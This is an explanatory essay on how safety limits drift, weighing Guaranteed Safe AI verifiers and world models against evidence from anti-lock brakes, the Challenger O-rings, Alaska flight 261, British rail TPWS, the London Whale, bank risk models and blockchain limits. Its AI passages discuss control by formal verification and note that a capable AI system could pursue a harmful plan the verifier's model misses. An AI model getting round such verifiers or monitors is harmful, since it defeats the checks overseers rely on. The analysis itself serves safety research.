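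Some of the disagreement is about what the proponents promised. Dickson believed they expected to guarantee failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the framework does not depend on this, because the specification can include probabilities of harm. Ammann likewise distinguishes several kinds of guarantee, from a proof that two subsystems never run at the same time to a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. She adds that a model that allows for uncertainty does not need complete data about the starting state.

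The dispute over DNA screening is more substantial. Dickson doubted that anyone could prove a synthesiser safe, because predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body in detail. Ammann answers that a narrower check would be enough. The verifier could compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair would let the virus enter. If none would, the virus cannot infect a person. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she acknowledges that it is beyond current capabilities.

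In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may shorten that greatly, but Ammann's test still depends on knowing every route a virus can take into a cell. If researchers have missed one, the range is too narrow, as it is in a braking model that ignores oil.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks. To cause harm, a system only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, whereas the verifier's model has to cover every plan the system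 might propose. The system's own model may also be inside a neural network that nobody can interpret.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and no one has a good answer yet for systems in open-ended contact with people. Dickson's objection is strongest for those systems and weakest for something like a brake, which engineers can measure as often as they like.

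### Do people use up added safety?

In the robot example, the operator moves to the edge because the calculation assumes they want to earn as much as possible. Researchers have studied whether people behave this way, often by observing drivers whose cars have become safer. Rasmussen's example was anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer. Part of his evidence came from Munich.

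Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, describe a study in which researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without these brakes. The researchers were testing *risk homeostasis*, the theory that drivers keep to a level of risk they accept, so a device that doesn't change that level brings no lasting benefit. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The two groups had about the same overall crash rate but different types of crash. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated for the better brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

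Random assignment means the result cannot simply reflect reckless drivers choosing better-equipped cars. But these were professional drivers in one city, and later studies of ordinary motorists had less consistent results.

American crash data at first looked similar to the Munich result. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) cites an analysis in which cars with anti-lock brakes had 24% fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. Other analyses found a clearer benefit. RACV's *Evaluation of Anti-lock Braking Systems Effectiveness*, a review for an Australian motoring club, includes a comparison of more than 60,000 crashes, which found that the brakes reduced overall crash rates by 9 to 11% but did not reduce the rate of deaths.

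Mazzae and colleagues measured speeds from bridges over four Ohio highways to see whether drivers were using the better brakes to go faster. They recorded nearly 10,000 licence plates and used vehicle records to identify cars with anti-lock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster on average at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that drivers were not compensating in everyday traffic. However, they measured only speed, so they would have missed the inattention that Aschenbrenner and Biehl found.

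Mazzae and colleagues describe a closed-course experiment which suggests that drivers compensate for anti-lock brakes by driving faster only after practising with them. Of the 80 drivers, 40 drove with anti-lock brakes after hearing about their benefits, and half of these also practised emergency braking for 30 minutes. Only those 20 drove significantly faster than drivers with ordinary brakes. On real roads, most people get little such practice. When researchers pushed a foam car into drivers' paths on a dry test track, 69% did not brake hard enough to activate the system or lock the wheels. In a national survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes. Drivers' failure to use the brakes properly may therefore explain part of the disappointing safety record.

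*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, a study of one year of national data from Israel, found more speeding tickets among cars with certain safety systems. The link held only for people prone to breaking traffic rules, whom the researchers identified by their parking tickets.

Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, reviewed the wider literature and set out four conditions for compensation. People must notice the safety measure, be affected by it, have a motive to change their behaviour, and be free to change it. According to the review, no compensation is expected where behaviour is tightly controlled. This favours the hard constraint, since the warehouse robot cannot go faster than the verifier allows.

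People around the robot can still change their behaviour. British researchers whose work the Flemish centre reviewed found that after seat belts became compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, but deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Drivers may have taken less care because they felt protected, and so killed more pedestrians and cyclists, but the researchers did not rule out other causes.

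With a verified system, the extra carelessness could come from the people around it. Warehouse staff who have seen the robots stop every time may start crossing aisles without looking. If they get used to stepping out 2.5 metres ahead of a robot, a 3-metre stopping distance is no longer safe, even with perfect brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might similarly become more aggressive around self-driving cars, so that a failure rate from earlier testing would no longer apply. In both cases, the change in people's behaviour would move the boundary of safe operation without changing the verified envelope.

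### A known boundary or a wide margin

The robot calculation supports Rasmussen's preference for a known boundary over a wide margin, provided that people know the boundary precisely and a small overshoot does little harm.

With no margin, the chance of a violation is 50% for any σ. But the average overshoot, counting stops within the limit as zero, is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. If σ is 20 centimetres, the average overshoot is 8 centimetres. If better measurements reduce σ to 2 centimetres, it falls to 8 millimetres, which is unlikely to injure anyone. With some other limits, even a small error may cause serious harm. If a DNA company's model slightly underestimates the danger of a sequence, the synthesiser may produce a complete pathogen.

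A verifier also changes the choice that Rasmussen described. Workers could use up the margins he had in mind as they did the job, but a margin inside the envelope stays until somebody amends it. How long it lasts may depend on its cost. A margin of 3σ costs the warehouse about $12 an hour for each robot when σ is 20 centimetres, and about $1 when σ is 2 centimetres. At the higher cost, an operator who has never seen the margin prevent an accident will have a strong motive to ask for it to be cut.

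## Whether written limits stopped drift in spaceflight, aviation and railways

The American space shuttle programme and Alaska Airlines both had written safety limits with a formal approval process. Engineers and managers changed those limits through official procedures, and people died. This suggests that invisible boundaries of safe operation and soft rules are not the only causes of drift. British railways went further than written limits and had a machine apply the brakes.

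### The shuttle's O-rings

Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel cases, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. In January 1986 a joint in one of Challenger's boosters leaked hot gas, which destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, traced the fault to the 1970s. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The programme's rules also required the shuttle to survive the failure of one O-ring, so the second had to work as a backup.

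| Date | What engineers learned | What managers decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Reviewers did not discuss it before the next flight |
| 1982 to March 1983 | The second ring might not seal once pressure bent the joint | NASA listed the joint as having no backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February to March 1984 | Two more primary rings had eroded | Reviewers accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches |
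| January to February 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed two primary rings in joints between cases | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but... acceptable" |
| June to July 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 | The booster project manager imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |

The March 1984 decision looks much like a verification. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had held its seal in a laboratory test. The margin was only about 5%, but the arithmetic was correct. But the calculation assumed that the primary ring would seal. On the flight with the 0.171-inch erosion, the primary ring did not seal, so gas flowed past it for longer. By then Thiokol had lowered its predicted maximum to 0.070 inches, less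 than half the erosion that inspectors found.

That ring came from the joint between a booster and its nozzle. Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the Commission, suggested to the project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that the failed prediction should also have cast doubt on the analysis of the joints between cases. The failure of one of those joints later destroyed Challenger. Mulloy replied that NASA had blamed a leak test run at such low pressure that it could miss a ring that was not sealing.

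NASA's remedy was to test at higher pressure, but the test air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As the pressure in the nozzle test rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers at both organisations knew that the test could cause erosion, and accepted that risk to make sure the rings sealed.

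The scope of the safety case also widened without anyone deciding to widen it. In a 1985 test, a compressed O-ring kept contact with a retreating metal surface at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. Challenger's joint was at 31°F, colder than on any earlier flight (minimum 53°F) or test firing (minimum 40°F). The night before the launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. The Commission added the flights without ring damage and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but only three incidents in the 20 warmer flights.

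The Commission thought NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a *normalisation of deviance*, in which engineers kept reinterpreting unexpected damage until it seemed normal. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which persuaded them that they understood the problem. Each launch went through four tiers of adversarial review, but senior reviewers relied on the project's own engineers for the analysis, so they ratified the engineers' conclusions. Staff had followed all the rules, which made them more confident that the shuttle was safe.

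The rules for changing the limit were weak in places. Mulloy could both impose and waive a launch constraint, and he waived this one for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer recommended closing the O-ring problem reports although nobody had fixed the fault. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error. The final review therefore did not list the constraint as open, and software that blocked launches with open constraints would have let this one proceed.

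NASA then reformed its reviews and set up a separate safety office, but according to Vaughan, the safety offices at its centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The design specifications had not allowed for such strikes, but NASA had come to accept them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the engineers' record of past damage to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger anomaly. After a large foam strike in October 2002, managers set a deadline for corrective action, then postponed it until after Columbia's final flight.

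### The screw in the tail

Alaska Airlines needed approval from an outside regulator to change its limits. *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the FAA, describes how the intervals grew before the crash of flight 261, which killed 88 people. Its figures for the early years, which come from the official investigation, differ from Dekker's.

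| Year | Task | New interval | Approval and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Greasing | 500 flight hours | Consistent with the manufacturer's advice of 600 to 900 |
| 1988 | Greasing | 1,000 hours | FAA approved; investigators could not establish the justification |
| 1991 | Greasing | 1,200 hours | As in 1988 |
| 1994 | Greasing | 1,600 hours | As in 1988 |
| 1996 | Greasing | 8 months, about 2,550 hours | FAA inspector accepted it; the airline cited the manufacturer's new interval of 3,600 hours |
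| 1985 | Wear check | 5,000 hours | FAA approved it with the airline's first maintenance programme for the aircraft |
| 1988 | Wear check | 26 months, about 6,400 hours | Needed FAA approval; no information on the evidence survives |
| 1996 | Wear check | 30 months, about 9,550 hours | FAA approved; the airline gave data from five aircraft |

The manufacturer's first maintenance plans for airlines had already replaced the designers' figure of 300 to 350 hours with 600 to 900 hours. A later committee raised the interval to 3,600 hours without considering the original figure or consulting the design engineers. Alaska's last interval of 2,550 hours was therefore well within the manufacturer's limit, and a verifier enforcing that limit would have accepted it.

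Switching the limit from flight hours to months let it loosen as the airline flew each aircraft more. In 1996 the interval between wear checks rose from 26 months to 30, an increase of only 15%, but in flight hours it rose by about half. At the 1988 flying rate, 30 months would have been about 7,400 hours, so more than two-thirds of the extra 3,150 hours came from busier aircraft. Alaska was the only American airline that did not also set a limit in flight hours, although the screw wears with use.

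No one judged the wear check on its own merits either. It was part of a large maintenance package, and when the FAA extended the interval for the whole package, the interval for the check grew too. The airline's review pulled out two other tasks, on wing doors and elevator hinges, because the five aircraft had a history of faults there. The screw had no significant history of trouble, and the NTSB objected that the airline and the FAA had apparently treated this as enough reason to check it less often.

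The intervals also depended on how fast engineers expected the nut to wear, which was about 0.001 inch per 1,000 hours. The nut could stay in service until the play between it and the screw reached 0.040 inches, and the threads start to give way at about 0.093 inches. At the expected rate, a nut at the limit would take 53,000 hours to reach that point, which makes a check every 9,550 hours look very cautious. In September 1997, mechanics measured the accident aircraft's nut at 0.040 inches, got 0.033 inches when they measured it again, and returned it to service. It failed within 9,000 flight hours, so it must have worn at roughly six times the expected rate or faster.

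The expected wear rate depended on the screw being greased. Mechanics greased it largely by feel through small openings, one technician signed off the job, and no inspector had to check it. Dekker notes that the recovered screw showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled time, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. The FAA's page on the accident, *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, adds that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads. One missed greasing leaves the screw without fresh grease for 1,000 hours if the interval is 500 hours, but for 5,100 hours if the interval is 2,550. The longer intervals between wear checks also gave mechanics fewer chances to notice the wear.

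Operating failures and definition drift therefore made each other worse. Dekker calls the process "drift into failure" and argues that normal people doing normal work produced it, one small step at a time. He also points out that, because of the changes, a wear check at 9,000 hours would have been a violation in 1985 but was on schedule by 1996. Dekker goes too far in saying that no rules were violated, since he also reports that the airline's only tool for the check did not meet the manufacturer's specifications.

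After the crash, the FAA ordered greasing every 650 hours and wear checks every 2,000 hours. The NTSB doubted that the 2,000-hour interval was short enough. On a Hawaiian Airlines aircraft, grit in the grease had worn one nut at 15 times the expected rate.

### When the accepted margin moves

The O-ring case fits the outward creep that Cook and Rasmussen describe, because the damage occurred before anyone accepted it. Such creep can add up quickly. If people usually exceed the limit by 10% and the organisation adopts half of the excess as its new limit each year, the limit grows by 5% a year and doubles in about 14 years.

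The greasing interval grew faster, by about 20% a year between 1987 and 1996. The airline applied for longer intervals, so its aircraft did not have to exceed the one in force.

Cook and Rasmussen's article *Going solid* takes its title from nuclear engineers' slang for a boiler completely filled with water, with no steam left to cushion changes in pressure. Hospitals "go solid" when every bed is full. In one American hospital, a patient could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. A patient in the recovery room was waiting for an intensive-care bed, whose occupant was waiting for a ward bed, whose occupant was waiting for a relative to take him home. The hospital stayed this way for about five weeks.

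Spare beds normally absorb such delays. Without them, a late car can affect surgery, so the hospital's position on Rasmussen's map moves in larger jumps. If a quiet period has already brought the accepted limit closer to the real one, a jump that was once harmless can cause an accident. If engineers built a verifier's world model when the hospital had spare beds, the model would understate the effects a single decision can have once those beds are gone.

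Flight 261 shows that a safety margin can shift a long way if it depends on a maintenance schedule that few people examine. This happened even in American commercial aviation, where Cook and Rasmussen consider margins relatively fixed.

*System dynamics* is a method for simulating how quantities build up and affect one another through feedback. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* applies it to an organisation under pressure to perform better. In the model, the boundary of acceptable performance drifts, and the simulations reproduce the behaviour that Rasmussen described. This shows that his account is internally consistent and that the forces he named are enough to produce the drift. The study cannot show how often real organisations behave this way, because the model is based on his account.

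### Brakes that the driver does not control

Britain's railways enforce some limits automatically. By the end of 2003, they had fitted the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), mainly at signals that protect junctions. When one of these signals is red, equipment between the rails transmits to trains passing over it. If a train passes the red signal or approaches it too fast, the system applies the emergency brakes whatever the driver does.

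TPWS is designed to stop a train before it reaches a point where it could hit another, not to prevent every train from passing a red signal. A very fast train may still run past that point. The risk from signals passed at danger fell sharply after the railways installed TPWS, but drivers' training and the trains themselves also improved in those years, so not all of the fall can be attributed to TPWS.

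Drivers still got past the system. After the brakes had stopped a train, the driver could reset the system and move off. The rules required a call to the signaller first, but some drivers misread why the brakes had come on, reset the system and continued past the red signal. Later cab displays make the reason for the braking clearer. In March 2015 the crew of a steam excursion train used a valve to isolate the equipment after an unwanted brake application. The train then passed a red signal and stopped across the junction at Wootton Bassett in Wiltshire.

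In both situations people bypassed the machine without changing the limit. A late driver has a reason to pass a red signal but no power to change the signalling. Cost influenced an earlier decision, when the railways chose TPWS over a more expensive system that supervises a train's speed continuously. TPWS is good evidence that mechanical enforcement reduces operating drift where it applies. It is much weaker evidence about definition drift, because the people under pressure on the day could not change the definition.

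### Drift seen from the wreckage

Histories like these can make a harmless decision look like a cause, because investigators start from a crash and trace the decisions that came before it. Suppose 80 airlines extend their maintenance intervals, 20 don't, and one in ten of each group has an accident. In eight of the ten accidents, investigators will find that the airline had extended its intervals, even though the extensions made no difference.

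*Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (Seattle Times, 2000) reports that inspections after the crash found problems with the screw assembly on six of Alaska's 34 MD-80s. US Airways greased its jackscrews at about the same interval, 2,500 hours, and had no reportable problems among 62 aircraft. If the six problems had been distributed by chance across the two fleets, the probability of all six falling on Alaska's aircraft would be about one in 690. Something besides the interval must have differed, perhaps how well mechanics applied the grease. This fits the NTSB's view that long intervals made poor greasing more dangerous, but it also means that an airline could use the same long interval and have no reportable problems.

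Some of NASA's limits also held. Vaughan and the Columbia board both report that the agency halted flights, sometimes for months, to correct faults that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. NASA was under the same budget pressure when it made these decisions. The board also rejected the Rogers Commission's comparison of the O-ring decisions to Russian roulette, because a player knows that death may be imminent and NASA's managers did not believe it was.

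*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume, states that Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter on the parallels between the two accidents. Her account and the board's therefore do not independently confirm each other.

Hindsight cannot explain everything, though, because engineers raised concerns about the joint before the accident. A NASA engineer called the unchanged design "unacceptable" in 1977. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that a joint failure could kill the crew. The maintenance intervals are also on record, whatever their effect. The limits did move, and the objection only casts doubt on how often such movement ends badly. The limit on twin-engine flights also moved a long way, but on better evidence and without a comparable disaster.

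### From written limits to verified ones

Written limits can drift even when the people responsible for them can see it happening. This suggests that drift doesn't need an invisible boundary, and the Alaska Airlines case also suggests that outside approval isn't enough to prevent it. But neither NASA nor the airline had a mechanism that enforced the limit and required an explicit change before anyone could exceed it.

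A verifier might have prevented Challenger's launch. If the specification had covered only temperatures at which engineers had tested the joint, it would have excluded 31°F, and someone would have had to widen it overnight to allow the launch. A monitor on the model's assumptions would also have detected a violation in June 1985, when inspectors found that a primary O-ring had not sealed. Yet the same verifier could have accepted the 1984 flights, because the predicted maximum erosion of an O-ring was 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches of erosion had still sealed in tests.

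The benefit would probably have been smaller for flight 261. A verifier could have kept an aircraft on the ground when greasing was overdue, but it would have relied on a technician's signature as proof that the screw had been greased. It would also have enforced the 2,550-hour interval that the FAA had accepted. We would need to study limits that a machine actually enforced, including many that never led to an accident, to learn whether such enforcement makes people more careful about amending limits or only more eager to amend them.

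## Limits that are computed or enforced by machine: banks and blockchains

Banks and blockchains express many of their limits as numbers that computers check continuously. At a bank, software calculates how much risk traders and lenders are taking, but the bank often builds the model behind the calculation, so banking offers evidence about people who control the model that limits them. A blockchain is a shared ledger that thousands of computers keep without a central operator. Each computer rejects any new entry that breaks the rules, so blockchains come closer than aircraft or railways to a limit that nobody can break in operation.

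### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Bruno Iksil, who placed many of the trades, held such large positions that other traders called him the London Whale. He worked in the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its report on the losses in March 2013.

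One of the CIO's limits applied to its *value at risk* (VaR), here the loss that it should not exceed on 95 trading days out of 100. Suppose traders hold a position of *N* dollars whose daily gain or loss per dollar follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The VaR is then 1.645σ*N*, and under a limit of *L* the largest permitted position is

*N* = *L*/(1.645σ)

Senior managers set *L*, but σ comes from a model. If a new model halves σ, the traders can double their position under the same limit.

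| Date in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-January | The CIO exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and took the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days |
| 23 January | Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary limit of $140 million for the whole bank |
| 27 January | The CIO's VaR reached $132 million under the old model |
| 30 January | The bank approved a new model, which put the figure at $66 million |
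| 31 March | The derivatives portfolio had a face value of $157 billion, up from $51 billion at the start of the year |
| 10 May | The bank withdrew the new model and restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million |

In Krasnovsky's formula, the margin under the $95 million limit went from −$37 million to +$29 million, although nobody had sold a position or raised the limit. The change appears in the formula as a change in *r*, just as it would if the traders had become more cautious, so anyone who uses the formula also needs to know whether the method of measuring *r* has changed.

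The CIO had a strong motive to welcome a lower figure. In late 2011 the bank had told it to reduce the capital its trades required, and traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio would cost about $500 million. They added offsetting positions instead, which made the portfolio larger. A mathematician in the CIO was already working on the new VaR model. According to JPMorgan's own inquiry, he reported to one of the portfolio's managers, who had told him to build it.

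A review group outside the CIO had to approve the model, and did so after only limited tests against past results. Staff then ran the model in spreadsheets, copying figures in by hand. To measure how much a rate had changed, one spreadsheet subtracted the old value from the new one and divided by their sum instead of their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, this gives 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The people who wanted the new model may have sincerely believed that the old one overstated risk. An error that halved the result looked to them like the improvement they expected, but one that doubled it would probably have prompted someone to check the spreadsheet.

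The VaR limit was also easy to ignore. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the Senate report, quotes its finding that the bank's risk measures served "not as ironclad limits, but as guidelines and red flags". Dimon told the investigators that a breach should lead to a conversation, not an automatic freeze. Between January and April, the CIO breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. In February another risk measure indicated a possible one-year loss of $6.3 billion, close to the actual loss, and a senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage".

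The case therefore combines operating drift with definition drift. If a computer had blocked every trade above the VaR limit, it would have stopped the CIO in mid-January. But it would have let the CIO resume trading at the end of the month, when the new model took effect, and it would have given the traders even more reason to hurry the model through.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Economists have studied data on many banks to find out how often banks adjust their models in their own favour, since one disaster cannot show this. Their studies concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Since 1988 the international rules of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision have required capital of at least 8% of a bank's *risk-weighted assets*. A loan with a risk weight of 50% counts for half its value, so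 it needs half as much capital as a loan of the same size with a weight of 100%.

Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could ask its supervisor for permission to estimate each borrower's probability of default with its own model. A fixed formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. For a typical loan to a large company, an estimated default probability of 2% a year results in a capital requirement of about 9.2% of the loan, and an estimate of 1% reduces this to about 7.4%. On a loan of €100 million, the lower estimate reduces the required capital by about €1.8 million, although the formula and the 8% minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets have not changed.

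In *The limits of model-based regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig used German records of individual loans to study what banks did with this freedom. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans from the same period, some under the bank's own model and others under standard weights. In a working-paper version, they found that the banks' estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money, yet had significantly lower risk weights.

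Those loans also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk and charged for it. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were further off at banks that gained more from low estimates. The financial crisis does not explain that difference between banks, although it began soon after the models came into use and even models built in good faith on data from calmer years would have predicted too few defaults.

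Banks often lend jointly to one company, which gives researchers several risk estimates for the same borrower. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared such estimates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. The borrower's condition cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for every bank. The result held after they allowed for lasting differences between banks.

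Traders' risk is easier to check than lenders' because results arrive every day. Banks report a VaR, a daily loss that they should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or about 2.5 days a year. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that after a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its VaR substantially more often in the following quarter. In their first draft, from 2014, they reported that a fall of one standard deviation tripled the number of these violations. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank has to understate its VaR by only about 19% to triple its violations.

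The Basel rules tried to make understatement unprofitable. For much of the period that Begley and colleagues studied, the main part of the capital charge for trading was the average reported VaR times a multiplier. The multiplier was 3 for a bank with up to four violations in 250 trading days and rose in steps to 4 for a bank with ten or more. For a bank whose true VaR is $100 million, the bell curve gives these results:

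| Reported VaR | Expected violations in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.5 | 3 | $300 million |
| $80 million | 8 | 3.75 | $300 million |
| $75 million | 10 | 4 | $300 million |
| $50 million | 31 | 4 | $200 million |

The penalty cancels the gain if a bank understates VaR by up to about 25%, but the multiplier stops rising beyond that point. A supervisor could still reject a model with 31 violations. Even a small understatement lowers the capital requirement at first, because the reported VaR falls immediately and the violations take months to accumulate. A bank that is short of capital this quarter may accept a higher capital charge next year.

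Bank equity tends to fall when markets are turbulent, and turbulence also makes honestly built models fail. Banks that under-report risk at such times could therefore be trying to save capital, or their models could simply be wrong. Begley and colleagues found the most under-reporting when risk to the whole financial system was high. To separate the two explanations, they used a point at which the Basel rules make the expected benefit of under-reporting jump. The results supported the view that the wish to save capital was a cause.

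Supervisors had to approve banks' models for calculating capital, so these studies, like the Alaska Airlines case, suggest that outside approval is a weak defence. The bank knows its borrowers and its model far better than the supervisor does. Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would work better. A simple rule leaves less to adjust, but if it required the same capital for every loan, banks would have a reason to choose the riskiest borrowers. The Basel Committee decided in 2017 to keep the models but limit what banks could gain from them, by requiring that a bank's risk-weighted assets not fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give.

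### How a blockchain enforces a rule

Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain currency, has run since January 2009. *Miners* compete, using computing power, to add blocks of transactions to the ledger. About every ten minutes, one of them adds a block and receives new coins and fees. Each *node*, a computer that keeps a copy of the ledger, checks the block against the rules and discards it if it breaks any. In September 2023, the mining company Marathon produced a block with its transactions in an invalid order. Nodes rejected it, and Marathon lost the reward of 6.25 bitcoins plus fees.

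The nodes' task resembles that of the verifier in guaranteed-safe AI, but it is easier. They can count coins and bytes exactly, so they don't need a model of the outside world or an estimate like σ. But they can't determine whether the limit is in the right place, because that still depends on the outside world.

Nobody can change Bitcoin's rules for everyone, because each node's owner decides which software to run. A change that makes the rules stricter is called a *soft fork*, and nodes with the old software still accept the new blocks. A change that allows something the old rules forbade is called a *hard fork*. Old nodes reject the new blocks, so the ledger splits in two unless nearly everyone upgrades. Tightening a limit is therefore much easier than loosening it, an asymmetry that a careful designer of amendment rules might choose.

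### The cap on bitcoins

A miner initially received 50 new bitcoins for each block, and the software halves this amount every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. The total can therefore never exceed

210,000 × 50 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 21,000,000

Nodes enforce this cap by checking that each block creates no more than its allowance, so they do not need to count all the coins in existence. The cap follows by induction, and the same kind of argument shows that a formally verified controller stays in its safe region.

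The cap protects people who hold bitcoins from dilution. Adding another million coins to the 21 million would reduce each holder's share by about 4.5%. Miners have reason to want a higher cap, because the halvings have cut their allowance from 50 coins a block to 3.125. Some developers worry that fees alone may eventually pay for too little mining to keep the ledger secure. Peter Todd, a long-standing Bitcoin developer, argued in 2022 for permanent rewards in currencies of this kind, but the cap has not changed.

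Bitcoin's software failed to enforce its supply cap once, in August 2010. Someone exploited a calculation error in the checking code to create about 184 billion bitcoins, and the nodes accepted the block. Developers released a corrected version within hours, and enough miners adopted it for a ledger without the extra coins to overtake the faulty one. The cap survived because a small group of people could act quickly when the checking code was wrong. Bitcoin was tiny then, and organising such a fast repair would be harder now.

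### Bitcoin's block limit

Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, limited blocks to 1 megabyte (MB) in 2010. The limit protects people who run nodes on ordinary computers, because every node must download and check every block. At 1 MB every ten minutes, the ledger grows by about 53 gigabytes a year. If blocks were so much larger that only big companies could run nodes, fewer people could independently check that blocks follow the rules, including the size limit.

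The limit also restricts how many payments fit in a block. At an average of 400 bytes per payment, a block holds 2,500, or about four a second worldwide. As blocks filled up, users had to bid against each other, and at the peak in December 2017 the average fee exceeded $50. From 2015 onwards, developers and companies proposed limits of 2 or 8 MB, or limits that would grow automatically. Opponents answered that larger blocks would concentrate control of the currency.

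Bitcoin's developers found a way to fit in more data through a soft fork. Their change, called Segregated Witness, moved the signatures that authorise payments into a separate part of the block that old nodes do not see. It also fixed a flaw that let outsiders alter a transaction's identifier. New nodes limit the block's *weight* instead of its size. If *B* is the size of the ordinary data and *W* the size of the signatures and related data, the rule is

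4*B* + *W* ≤ 4 million

An old node checks only *B*, which can never exceed 1 million bytes, so every block passes the old limit. The full block can be larger. If a share *w* of its data is in the separate part, its maximum size is 4/(4 − 3*w*) MB. The maximum is 1 MB when *w* is zero, 1.6 MB when *w* is one half, and nearly 4 MB when *w* is close to one.

Activating the change also involved a struggle over the amendment rule. The original plan required support in 95% of the blocks mined over about two weeks. Miners did not reach that threshold, and some node owners threatened to reject blocks from miners who withheld support. In July 2017 miners adopted a second rule under which 80% of them could force the rest to signal support, and Segregated Witness took effect on 24 August. Critics who expect pressure to shift from a limit to the rule for amending it could cite this case.

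People who wanted a larger ordinary limit had already split off on 1 August 2017 to start Bitcoin Cash, a separate currency that shares Bitcoin's transaction history up to that date and had a limit of 8 MB, later 32 MB. Another group, made up of companies, planned to double Bitcoin's own capacity by hard fork but cancelled the plan in November for lack of agreement. Bitcoin Cash has since traded at a small fraction of bitcoin's price.

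The new definition discounts data in the separate part because nodes do not need to keep signatures at hand to check later payments. In early 2023 people began to use that space for pictures, which the definition's supporters had not planned, and one image filled almost an entire block of nearly 4 MB. Those users had complied with the rule exactly, much as McBarnet's tax advisers did.

### Ethereum's gas limit

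Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs, has a limit that its participants can change without new rules. The system measures computation in units called *gas*, and the gas limit caps the total in each block. A simple payment uses 21,000 gas, so a block with a limit of 60 million has room for about 2,857 such payments. The limit protects nodes, which must repeat all the computation in a block before the next one arrives, about 12 seconds later. It also slows the growth of the *state*, the record of accounts and programs that nodes have to keep available.

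*Validators*, who deposit coins and take turns proposing blocks, set the limit. The Block's *Ethereum hits 45 million block gas limit in latest scaling move* explains that the limit adjusts automatically once more than 50% of them signal support. There is no formal ballot. Each proposer may move the limit up or down by just under 1/1024 of its previous value, and nodes reject a larger step. If a share *p* of validators want a higher limit and the others push back toward the old one, the limit grows on average by about

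(2*p* − 1)/1024

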